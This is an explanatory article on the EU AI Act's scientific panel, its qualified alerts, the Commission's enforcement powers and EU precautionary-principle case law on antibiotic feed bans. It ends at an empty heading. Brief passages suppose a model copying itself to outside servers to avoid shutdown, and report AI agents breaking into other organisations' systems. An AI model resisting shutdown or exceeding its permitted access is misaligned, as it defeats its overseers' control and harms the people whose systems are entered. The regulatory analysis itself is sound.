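# The EU AI Act's scientific panel and qualified alerts as scientific risk assessment for general-purpose AI models

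## What is the scientific panel, and why was it created?

The scientific panel of independent experts is a European Union (EU) advisory body of up to 60 members, chosen for their knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects. It helps the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, supervise the large AI models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, provides for the panel, and the Commission appointed the first members on 1 June 2026. They advise the Commission, help it design tests, and can formally warn it about a model through a "qualified alert", but they cannot give orders to companies.

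### The models and their risks

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are applications such as a program that ranks job candidates, and for the models those applications run on. National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, while only the Commission enforces the rules for models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model".

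A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT‑5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. Some of these models fall into a stricter class because they carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms and users that depend on the model.

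This definition includes foreseeable harm, so the Commission does not have to wait for an accident. The same article defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so somebody has to estimate both, sometimes for harms that have never happened. The European Commission gave examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026): chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

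Probability and severity are hard to measure, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The count includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. The Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, describes this figure as an initial threshold that approximates capability. It says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks.

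Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, judged that the Act's computation threshold was quickly going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel, based on factors such as the number of users, the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Expert judgment therefore matters most for models that fall below the threshold but may still be dangerous. Novelli and colleagues expected providers of these models to fight designation, possibly as far as the EU's Court of Justice.

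The duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give the firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

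For models with systemic risk, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page adds more. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
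- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The company that sells a model is the first to assess its dangers. The Commission can dispute that assessment, but to do so it needs people who understand the subject about as well as the company does.

### Four bodies in Brussels

Some of those people work in the AI Office. The Office has no separate legal existence, and the Act's references to it mean the Commission. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. These are small numbers for supervising every large model on the European market, and Novelli and colleagues had warned that the Office would have to compete for staff with some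 of the world's best-funded companies.

The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states, and the AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor attend as observers. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities. It cannot overrule those authorities, which Novelli and colleagues consider a weakness compared with the EU's data protection board.

The Advisory Forum represents other stakeholders. According to the European Commission, it has 174 members, selected from more than 700 applications across industry, civil society and academia, and its permanent members include the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards bodies. *Article 67* requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Forum writes opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them.

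The Commission selects the scientific panel's members for their scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of any AI provider. Unlike members of the other two bodies, they do not represent governments or interest groups.

Novelli and colleagues were not persuaded that the EU needed both a Forum and a panel. They found the reason for separating the two unclear and worried that so many bodies would be difficult to coordinate. The worry about coordination is fair, but they also describe the Forum as essentially an institutionalised form of lobbying, which is a decent reason to keep the panel separate. A body whose members represent interests is badly placed to make a neutral finding about how dangerous a product is, particularly when some of those members make or buy the product. There is also a practical difference, which the Commission settled only after Novelli and colleagues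 had written. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the "Panel Regulation" that governs how the panel works, panel members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative.

### What the panel is for

The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 151* page, says the panel is meant to support implementation and enforcement, especially the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models. Member states should also be able to draw on the same pool of experts, according to the recital. Marcelin describes the aim as centralising expertise, which makes sense when 27 countries and one small office all need advice from the same few specialists.

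Article 68(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page, lists the tasks. The panel is to:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at Union level;
- contribute to tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks;
- advise on which general-purpose models belong in the systemic-risk class;
- advise on the classification of general-purpose models and systems more broadly;
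- contribute to other tools and templates;
- support market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems already on sale, when they ask for help;
- support surveillance that crosses national borders;
- support the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, through which the Commission settles disputes over national measures against an AI system.

Most of these tasks involve helping with methods and with other people's investigations. The alerts and the advice on classification most directly require a view on a particular model. No task on the list requires the panel to fully assess how likely and how severe a given model's harms are. However, the European Commission describes the panel on its website as advising on the "assessment of the impacts and risks" of general-purpose models, and the AI Office could ask for such advice because the words "in particular" leave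 the list open-ended.

Small groups do the panel's work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead it and two contributors to help, after consulting the panel's chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat. The Commission may also appoint an individual panel member to test a model on its behalf. If the Commission thinks this could compromise the member's independence on a task they are already doing for the panel, it must give that task to someone else.

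### A late start

According to europeansources.info, the European Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, endorsed it on 21 May. The Act was published on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August. It left the panel's size and procedures to the Commission, which adopted the Panel Regulation on 7 March 2025. The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, a number meant to allow for varied expertise while keeping the panel workable, and sets renewable two-year terms.

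The European Commission began its search for members on 16 June 2025. Its announcement, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, with expertise in areas such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of training compute. Applications closed on 14 September, when the panel was already overdue. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for having the Board, the Forum and the panel in place, the same day model providers' duties began to apply. The appointments came almost ten months later, when the Commission announced 60 panel members and the new Forum in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

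The delay did some harm, though probably not much. For most of the first year in which providers had to assess systemic risks, the AI Office discussed those assessments with them without a panel to consult. But the Office also had no enforcement powers in that period, so it could not have responded to an alert by compelling anyone to act. Those powers began on 2 August 2026, two months after the panel's members were appointed. The next day, the Commission wrote that the panel had "recently" held its first meeting. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone enforcement of the rules on models.

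Under its new powers, the European Commission can demand information and access to a model for testing, require risk mitigation, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussion is not enough.

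### Acting before the proof is in

A decision to take a model off the market because of what it might do would draw on the precautionary principle, an older part of EU law that lets authorities act against a risk before anyone has fully proved that it exists or how serious it is. To prevent bans based on mere guesswork, EU law divides the decision into two stages. In scientific risk assessment, experts establish how likely and how serious a harm is, and how uncertain their judgment remains. In risk management, which is political, the responsible authority sets the level of risk that society should accept and chooses the measure. For example, if a model might help an amateur make a nerve agent, experts can estimate how much it adds to what the amateur could find elsewhere, how many people an attack might kill, and how uncertain both estimates are. The Commission must decide whether Europeans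 should accept that risk and whether the right response is a technical fix or a withdrawal, since experts have no special authority on those questions. The EU courts expect the scientific assessment to come first and the experts' advice to be excellent, independent and transparent.

The Commission can now act against a model because of harms that are foreseeable but unproved. Of the bodies that advise it under the Act, only the scientific panel has members selected for both their scientific knowledge and their independence from AI companies. If the Commission has to defend such a decision in court, the panel's work is an obvious place to look for supporting scientific evidence. Neither Article 68 nor Recital 151 mentions precaution, however, and the legislators may not have had it in mind when they created the panel. Does the panel give the Commission the expert assessment that EU law expects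 before precautionary action?

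## What is a qualified alert, and what happens after one is sent?

A qualified alert is a written warning, with reasons, that the scientific panel sends to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose AI model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or take other action. An alert is the most formal step the panel can take on its own authority, but it is a fairly modest one, because the AI Office may decide to do nothing and the Commission can take all the same actions without an alert.

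### Grounds and contents

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel send a qualified alert on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The first is that the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The second is that it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, which defines the systemic-risk class. Many dangerous models would satisfy both.

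"Reason to suspect" is a low standard because panel members need some basis for thinking that a model is dangerous, but do not have to show that it probably is. The words "concrete identifiable" make the risk ground somewhat harder to meet. The Act does not define them, but they most naturally mean that the panel must describe a specific way that a particular model could cause harm. Test results showing that a named model copies itself to outside servers when someone tries to shut it down would probably be enough, but a general worry that large models may one day escape human control would not.

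The classification ground is useful when a provider doesn't report its model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that it will. Some providers may miss the deadline, or dispute that their training run passed 10^25 operations. The Commission recruited specialists in measuring computation for the panel, and they might work out from public information that a model had passed this threshold. The AI Office would want to know that even if the model had never done anything alarming.

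An alert must give reasons and include at least the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what members have gathered themselves. The panel does not have to estimate how likely or how severe the harm is, so a two-page letter could meet the legal minimum.

### How the panel decides to send one

Panel members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, so the AI Office cannot prevent one by declining to ask for it. To help members gather evidence, the European Commission's Panel Regulation also allows the chair to ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with outside stakeholders if at least three members want one. The hearing's conclusions become public.

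The experts do this work unpaid, because Article 9 of the regulation provides payment for rapporteurs and contributors only when the AI Office has requested the task. Most members have academic jobs, and those who suspect a problem will have to look into it in their own time.

Any group of members can draft an alert, but sending it requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If 30 members vote in favour and four vote against, the alert fails. According to the regulation's preamble, this majority is required because an alert can have serious implications for the provider. That is reasonable, since a company could lose customers over news of an alert before anyone had checked whether the experts were right.

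Requiring a majority to send an alert is demanding for a panel of specialists. Its members' fields range from cyberattacks to biological weapons to manipulation, and few will know much about all of these. If six members who understood biological weapons agreed that a model was dangerous, they would need to persuade 25 colleagues, most of whom would have to take their word for much of it. A rapporteur needs the support of only a third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask the AI Office for a provider's documents.

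The panel could soften the majority rule a little. Its rules of procedure must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this method for alerts, members too busy to respond would help an alert pass instead of blocking it. It is debatable whether silence amounts to a decision by a majority of the members, and a well-advised provider would probably argue that it does not.

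After the vote passes, the panel sends the alert and its supporting evidence through a secure interface provided by the AI Office. The panel can later correct, modify or withdraw the alert, for example if the provider fixes the fault or a member finds a mistake in the analysis.

### Two weeks at the AI Office

Article 19 of the Panel Regulation requires the AI Office to evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to launch any measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which cover information requests, model evaluations and corrective measures. The AI Office does not have to establish by then that the model is dangerous, which would be hard to do in two weeks.

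The two weeks run from the day the AI Office receives a complete alert. If the Office demands more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. On the wording of Article 19, the full two weeks begin again when the information arrives. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Office can demand more information. It also makes "the requesting member" responsible for answering, even though an alert comes from the panel as a whole. That phrase looks like a leftover from the almost identical rule on information requests.

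If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which has no veto. The secretariat, after consulting the panel's chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. These three do not have to be the people who wrote the alert.

If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and Article 19(1) of the Panel Regulation does not require it to notify the panel and give its reasons. A majority of the panel could therefore warn of a danger to the whole Union and never learn why the Office disagreed. The Regulation does impose this duty when the Office refuses the panel's request for information from a provider (Article 16(3)) or a national authority's request for the panel's help (Article 14(5)). The Office must also report regularly to the Board on the panel's information requests, but it must tell the Board about an alert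 only if measures will follow.

This may well be an oversight. The AI Office has to keep working with these experts, so in practice it would probably give them its reasons. EU institutions also have a general duty to give reasons for their legal acts, which might apply here if a court treated closing an alert as a reviewable decision.

The provider has much stronger procedural protections. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, extends the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance to model providers. Under that regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand.

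An alert does not oblige the Commission to take any action towards the provider. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page, also from the preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but where the two differ, the article prevails. The only firm obligation an alert creates is that the AI Office must evaluate it and reach a decision on time.

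### What an alert can lead to

For a model not already classed as having systemic risk, the most important result would be that the Commission designates it as such, based on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. The provider then takes on the stricter duties, and the model goes on a public list. The provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new and detailed reasons.

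The Act is slightly unclear about which alerts can lead to designation. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), the risk ground. It would be expected to cite the classification ground in Article 90(1)(b), since an alert on that ground is about whether the model may belong in the stricter class. Article 51 refers to designation after an alert without naming a ground. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from a non-profit that works on AI risk, does not distinguish between the grounds either.

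The mismatch should do little harm, because the Commission can treat a classification alert as useful information and designate the model on its own initiative. A careful panel would still cite both grounds when the evidence allowed. The Panel Regulation has a similar problem. It requires the AI Office to close an alert if it launches no measure under Articles 91 to 93, but designation falls under Article 52. If the Commission responded only by designating the model, the AI Office would apparently have to close the alert that had prompted the decision.

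The usual first step against a provider is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act already requires the provider to keep, plus any other information "necessary" for assessing compliance. The compliance requirement barely limits the Commission when a model is in the systemic-risk class, because the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, so almost any question about danger is also a question about compliance. Providers of other models have narrower duties, and the Commission would have to connect its questions to those. It could argue that Article 90 allows it, after an alert, to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which sounds broader.

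If documents are not enough, the next step is to evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must first consult the Board. If the information it has gathered is insufficient, it can then test the model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert on the risk ground, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. If the panel sends an alert about a model outside the class, the Commission may therefore have to designate the model as posing systemic risks before it can test how serious those risks are. It could try to avoid this by testing for compliance instead, but only after an information request had left gaps.

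The Commission may bring in outside experts to run the tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fines, allows the Commission to appoint scientific panel members directly, without an open call. A provider can object in writing that an expert is not independent or not qualified.

Finally, the Commission can request measures from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds, which the Commission can request when "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" that the risk exists across the Union. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requesting any measures, the AI Office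 may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the matter.

A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses one of these requests, or gives misleading information, risks the Act's fine of up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

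The table shows what each step requires. The last row comes from the 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines.

| Step | Who decides | What the rules require first |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an alert | Any panel members | No threshold |
| Sending an alert (Article 90) | A majority of all panel members | "Reason to suspect" a concrete identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the Article 51 conditions |
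| Designation (Articles 51 and 52) | Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged on the Annex XIII criteria |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | For documents the Act already requires, no threshold; for anything else, that the information is "necessary" to assess compliance |
| Evaluation of compliance (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Insufficient information from earlier requests |
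| Evaluation of systemic risk (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | A model already in the systemic-risk class; no stated level of suspicion |
| Measures to comply with basic duties (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate", plus "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation |
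| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Urgent interim measures | Commission | Urgency because of a risk of serious damage, plus a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act |

The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can make a company add a safeguard. As worded, Article 93 requires neither before the Commission can make the company take the model off the market, even though that step is more severe.

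One possible explanation is that withdrawal is also meant for providers who refuse to obey the rules, where there may be no test result to cite. But it would be strange for a withdrawal based on danger to need less evidence than a milder measure, and a court might well demand more evidence than the text requires.

The table also shows the limits of an alert. The panel's suspicion can lead the Commission to evaluate a model, but the Commission can seek mitigation measures only if the evaluation itself gives rise to concern. An alert is also not enough for interim measures, which the Commission can use to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Those measures require a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law, and a model can be dangerous even if its provider has complied. In practice, though, the evidence behind an alert might also show that the provider had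 failed to assess or reduce an obvious risk.

### Acting without an alert

The Commission can use every power in the table without hearing from the panel. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a case can also begin on the Commission's own initiative or with a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Under *Article 88*, national market surveillance authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers where that would help them do their own work.

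So far the Commission has acted on providers' disclosures and its own judgment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information on security, safety and copyright. In September its spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

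In October the European Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The scientific panel contributed questions to those requests, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Neither source mentions a qualified alert.

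An alert is therefore most likely to matter when the AI Office has missed a danger or is reluctant to deal with it. It forces a decision within a fixed period, though it gives the Office no new powers. It also puts a majority of the Commission's chosen experts on record, and having ignored them would be awkward if the model later caused harm.

### One alert through the calendar

Suppose a small company releases a model in Europe in January 2027. Training the model took far fewer than 10^25 operations, so it is outside the systemic-risk class. Independent researchers then publish tests in which the model breaks into corporate networks without human help.

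On Monday 11 January, four panel members start drafting an alert. The panel votes on 1 February, with 34 members in favour, nine against and 17 not voting. The alert passes with three more votes than it needs. It cites both grounds, and the panel sends it through the secure interface on Tuesday 2 February. The AI Office has until 16 February to decide.

On 11 February the AI Office asks for the full records of the researchers' tests. The panel members obtain the records and send them on 25 February, and the new deadline is 11 March. On 9 March, five weeks after the alert first arrived, the AI Office decides to follow up on the alert. It informs the Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

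The Commission sends the company a request for information on 15 March and gives it four weeks to reply. The answers are vague about safety testing but show that the model already has many business users and can operate with little supervision. On 17 May the Commission designates the model as one with systemic risk. The company must now assess and reduce those risks, and it cannot ask the Commission to reconsider the designation until 17 November.

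In June the AI Office consults the Board about an evaluation, and the Commission demands access to the model. Two outside experts, one of them a panel member, test it over the summer. In late September they confirm that the model can break into well-defended networks, and the Commission concludes that its concern is serious and substantiated.

The AI Office opens a structured dialogue in October. The company offers to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted security firms, and in November the Commission makes that commitment binding. If the company had refused, the Commission could have requested the same restrictions after hearing the company's objections. If the company had ignored the request, the Commission could have started proceedings to fine it. The Commission would then have had to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

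The process takes about ten months, and the law sets very few of the time limits. It fixes the AI Office's two-week limit and the six months a provider must wait before seeking reassessment, but the Commission chooses how long to wait for documents, how long to test and when to decide. The provider can keep selling the model throughout, unless the Commission finds signs of an infringement early on and orders an interim halt.

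## What do EU courts require of science before precautionary action?

Before a public authority takes precautionary action against a product, EU courts expect scientific experts to have assessed the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. The authority may then disagree with the experts, but only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. Most of these rules come from two judgments that the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, gave on 11 September 2002. Both cases were about antibiotics in animal feed, and the manufacturers lost.

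### The antibiotic in the feed

For more than thirty years, farmers had given animals such as pigs and poultry small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster on less feed. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer, sold it purely for animals. But virginiamycin is a streptogramin, and two other antibiotics in that family, pristinamycin and Synercid, are human medicines. According to *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), doctors made little use of either drug at the time, but they might soon have needed both as a last resort because dangerous hospital bacteria were becoming resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment.

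The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that the human drugs would then stop working. Pfizer did not seriously contest that resistance built up in animals, or that bacteria resistant to virginiamycin could also resist related drugs. It did contest that resistance passed from animals to people, and everyone in the case accepted that nobody had yet proved this for streptogramins.

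Denmark banned virginiamycin from animal feed in January 1998. Its state veterinary laboratory had found the same resistance gene, satA, in bacteria from farm animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, and it could not rule out that the gene itself would transfer between animal and human bacteria. It conceded that there was no serious threat yet, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins.

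The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion. In July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and it sharply criticised the Danish data. The Danish scientists had shown the gene moving between bacteria in a laboratory dish, but those bacteria were closely matched and had been selected for their readiness to exchange genes. A Dutch farmer carried resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint as his chickens', but SCAN thought it wrong to generalise from one man. France had used streptogramins in both feed and medicine for over twenty years, yet in a survey of about 1,000 samples of MRSA, a dangerous hospital bacterium, from French hospitals, 98.5% still responded to the human drugs.

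However, SCAN did not declare the product safe. Its members shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in livestock, and they said that a full risk assessment required figures for how much resistance moved from farm animals to people. They were confident that no harm would occur while researchers collected those figures.

Denmark then sent the Commission a new study, in which satA had moved between bacteria inside the guts of live rats. SCAN reviewed it in November and recorded, in a single sentence, that it contained no new information, but the Commission and the Council thought it was important new evidence. On 17 December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed, and told the Commission to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000.

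Pfizer sued to annul the ban and asked for it to be suspended until the judgment. The Court's president refused the suspension in June 1999 because economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to a press release (Court of First Instance, 1999).

### How much proof is enough

The Court held that an authority does not have to wait for people to come to harm (paragraph 141) and does not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious (paragraph 142). Pfizer had argued for a stricter test, under which the EU institutions had to show that the harm was likely, even if it had not happened yet.

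But the Court also held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (paragraph 143). The scientific data available when the authority acts must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it (paragraph 144). The Court agreed with Pfizer that no authority may insist on "zero risk", since scientists can never show that an additive carries no danger at all, now or in the future (paragraphs 145 and 152).

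The Court also distinguished a hazard, which is any product or process that could cause harm, from a risk, which takes account of how probable the harm is (paragraph 147). A risk assessment has to cover both the probability and the severity of harm (paragraph 148), as does the AI Act's definition of risk. In the Court's view, SCAN had confirmed that virginiamycin was a hazard but had found too few data to complete a risk assessment (paragraph 220).

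The judgment sets no minimum probability, and could hardly do so, because deciding what level of risk is acceptable is part of the political stage of the decision (paragraph 151). The authority may consider how large the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether it might be delayed (paragraph 153). A small chance of a permanent disaster can therefore justify action where the same chance of a minor nuisance would not. The authority still needs some scientific basis for thinking that the chance exists.

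### Who has to assess the risk

The scientific stage must come first (paragraph 155). The authority must entrust it to scientific experts (paragraph 157), who follow a standard four-stage process from identifying the hazard to characterising the risk. Their work must allow the authority to decide in light of the best available data and the latest international research (paragraph 158).

The experts' advice must also rest on "the principles of excellence, independence and transparency" (paragraph 159). The Court took these three words from Commission documents, including the decision that created SCAN, and did not define them. Its treatment of two committees gives some idea of what they mean.

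The Court had no doubt that SCAN's opinion on virginiamycin was excellent, independent and transparent (paragraph 209). SCAN's rules required each opinion to answer the Commission's question, explain the science and record any minority views, and the Commission then published it.

The Standing Committee, which consisted of representatives of the member states and the Commission, did not meet the Court's standard for scientific advice. It had discussed the rat study, and the Council argued that this was enough because scientists from the member states had assisted the Committee's members. The Court replied that the Committee was a political body, whatever its members' qualifications (paragraph 283). However good the analysis may have been, it was also not transparent, because nobody had published it (paragraph 287). Scientific advisers therefore have to be independent of the governments that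 will take the decision, and outsiders have to be able to read their reasoning. Later rulings on experts' conflicts of interest have added to the requirement of independence.

The Court required the assessment to be as thorough as possible in the particular circumstances (paragraph 162). A full assessment may need years of research, and an authority that always had to wait for it could never take precautions. If the data are too thin, the authority must choose between waiting for more and acting on what it has (paragraph 161). Urgency also matters, according to the Court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). But an institution cannot excuse a gap in the assessment by pointing to problems in running its own departments or committees (paragraph 276).

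If the company sues, the authority must show that it made as thorough an assessment as it could, and that the assessment gave it enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that the product posed a risk (paragraph 165). The Court was strict about this procedure because the precautionary principle lets an authority seriously damage a business on the basis of incomplete knowledge, which makes procedural guarantees even more important than usual (paragraphs 170 to 172).

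### Disagreeing with the experts

The Council banned the product even though SCAN, the EU's own expert committee, had seen no immediate risk. The Court held that SCAN's opinion did not bind the institutions, because the law gave the committee only an advisory role (paragraph 196). In the Court's words, "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority" (paragraph 201). An expert committee supplies a reasoned analysis of the facts, but it cannot have the final say because, unlike the Commission, it is not accountable to elected politicians.

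The authority must still check whether the experts' reasoning is complete, coherent and relevant (paragraph 198). If it departs from their conclusions, it must explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion (paragraph 199). It can support that explanation with a further opinion from the same committee or with other evidence of at least equal weight. It can also rely on the parts of the committee's reasoning that it accepts.

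The Council had taken this last route. It accepted SCAN's findings that resistance to virginiamycin meant resistance to the human drugs, that hospital infections were becoming harder to treat, and that livestock might hold a reservoir of resistance genes. But it drew a different conclusion from them. SCAN wanted figures before anyone completed the assessment, but the Council did not want to risk losing a drug of last resort while researchers looked for them.

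The Court found this reasonable. Segnana (2002) reports in *The Precautionary Principle* that the Court relied on antibiotic resistance being "virtually irreversible" and cited three scientific studies that supported a link between feed and human resistance. Pfizer objected that Danish hospitals were coping well, that new antibiotics would be developed, and that the bacteria mostly threatened patients with already weak immune systems. The Court answered that the institutions had to consider the whole Community rather than just Denmark, that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting very sick patients is a valid aim. The Court only had to check the Council's assessment for obvious errors, and it found none.

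Later research suggests that waiting for SCAN's figures would have meant a long delay. When the US regulator published its draft *Virginiamycin Risk Assessment* (2004), it still could not say firmly whether giving streptogramins to food animals contributed to resistant *E. faecium* infections in people through food, let alone by how much. It had to work with scenarios, one of which assumed that 10% of the risk came from this use in animals. Pfizer could fairly have replied that, six years after the ban, nobody had firmly established the danger either.

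### Acting without an opinion

Pfizer said that the institutions could not use the rat study without a proper opinion from SCAN, which had given none. The legislation on feed additives did not require the institutions to consult SCAN, but the Court held that where the facts are particularly complex, an authority may act without an opinion from the committee set up for that purpose only in exceptional circumstances, and only with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (paragraph 270). Consultation can therefore be close to compulsory even when the legislation makes it optional.

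The Council replied that SCAN had considered the study. The Court refused to count SCAN's one-sentence remark as a scientific opinion, because the Commission had made no written request and SCAN had given no explanation (paragraphs 274 to 277). Even a conclusion from the right experts needed reasons. Without them, nobody could tell whether the Commission had understood why the study had not persuaded SCAN, or whether it had a sound basis for disagreeing.

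The Court still ruled for the institutions on this point, concluding that they knew enough about the study's limits to use it as additional evidence (paragraph 298). SCAN's earlier opinion had discussed how satA moves between bacteria and explained the weaknesses of that kind of experiment. Pfizer had made similar criticisms, and the Danish researchers themselves described their result as an indication and not a proof.

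The second judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), went further by upholding the ban on a product that SCAN had never given an opinion on before the Council banned it. Alpharma made that product, bacitracin zinc, which was another of the four antibiotics in the ban. A working group of EU scientists was examining antibiotic resistance in general, but its report was not due until mid-1999. The Court applied the same test of exceptional circumstances (paragraphs 209 and 213).

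It did so because the institutions already knew a lot about similar products from SCAN's opinions on the other antibiotics in the ban and from reports by international and national bodies. According to the press release in Times Higher Education, the Court accepted a "horizontal approach", in which the institutions excluded from feed every antibiotic also used to treat people. An authority can therefore sometimes apply evidence about one product to another, if both share the property that makes them dangerous and somebody has studied that property properly.

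It is unclear how exceptional the circumstances must be, because the institutions won both cases despite lacking an opinion on an important point in each. The press release describes the exception more broadly than the judgments do. Under its wording, an authority needs the committee's view unless it can ensure that it is acting on "an equivalent scientific basis". This may be closer to what the Court did. Neither version allows an authority to act if it has neither an opinion nor good evidence from elsewhere.

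### The Commission's guidelines

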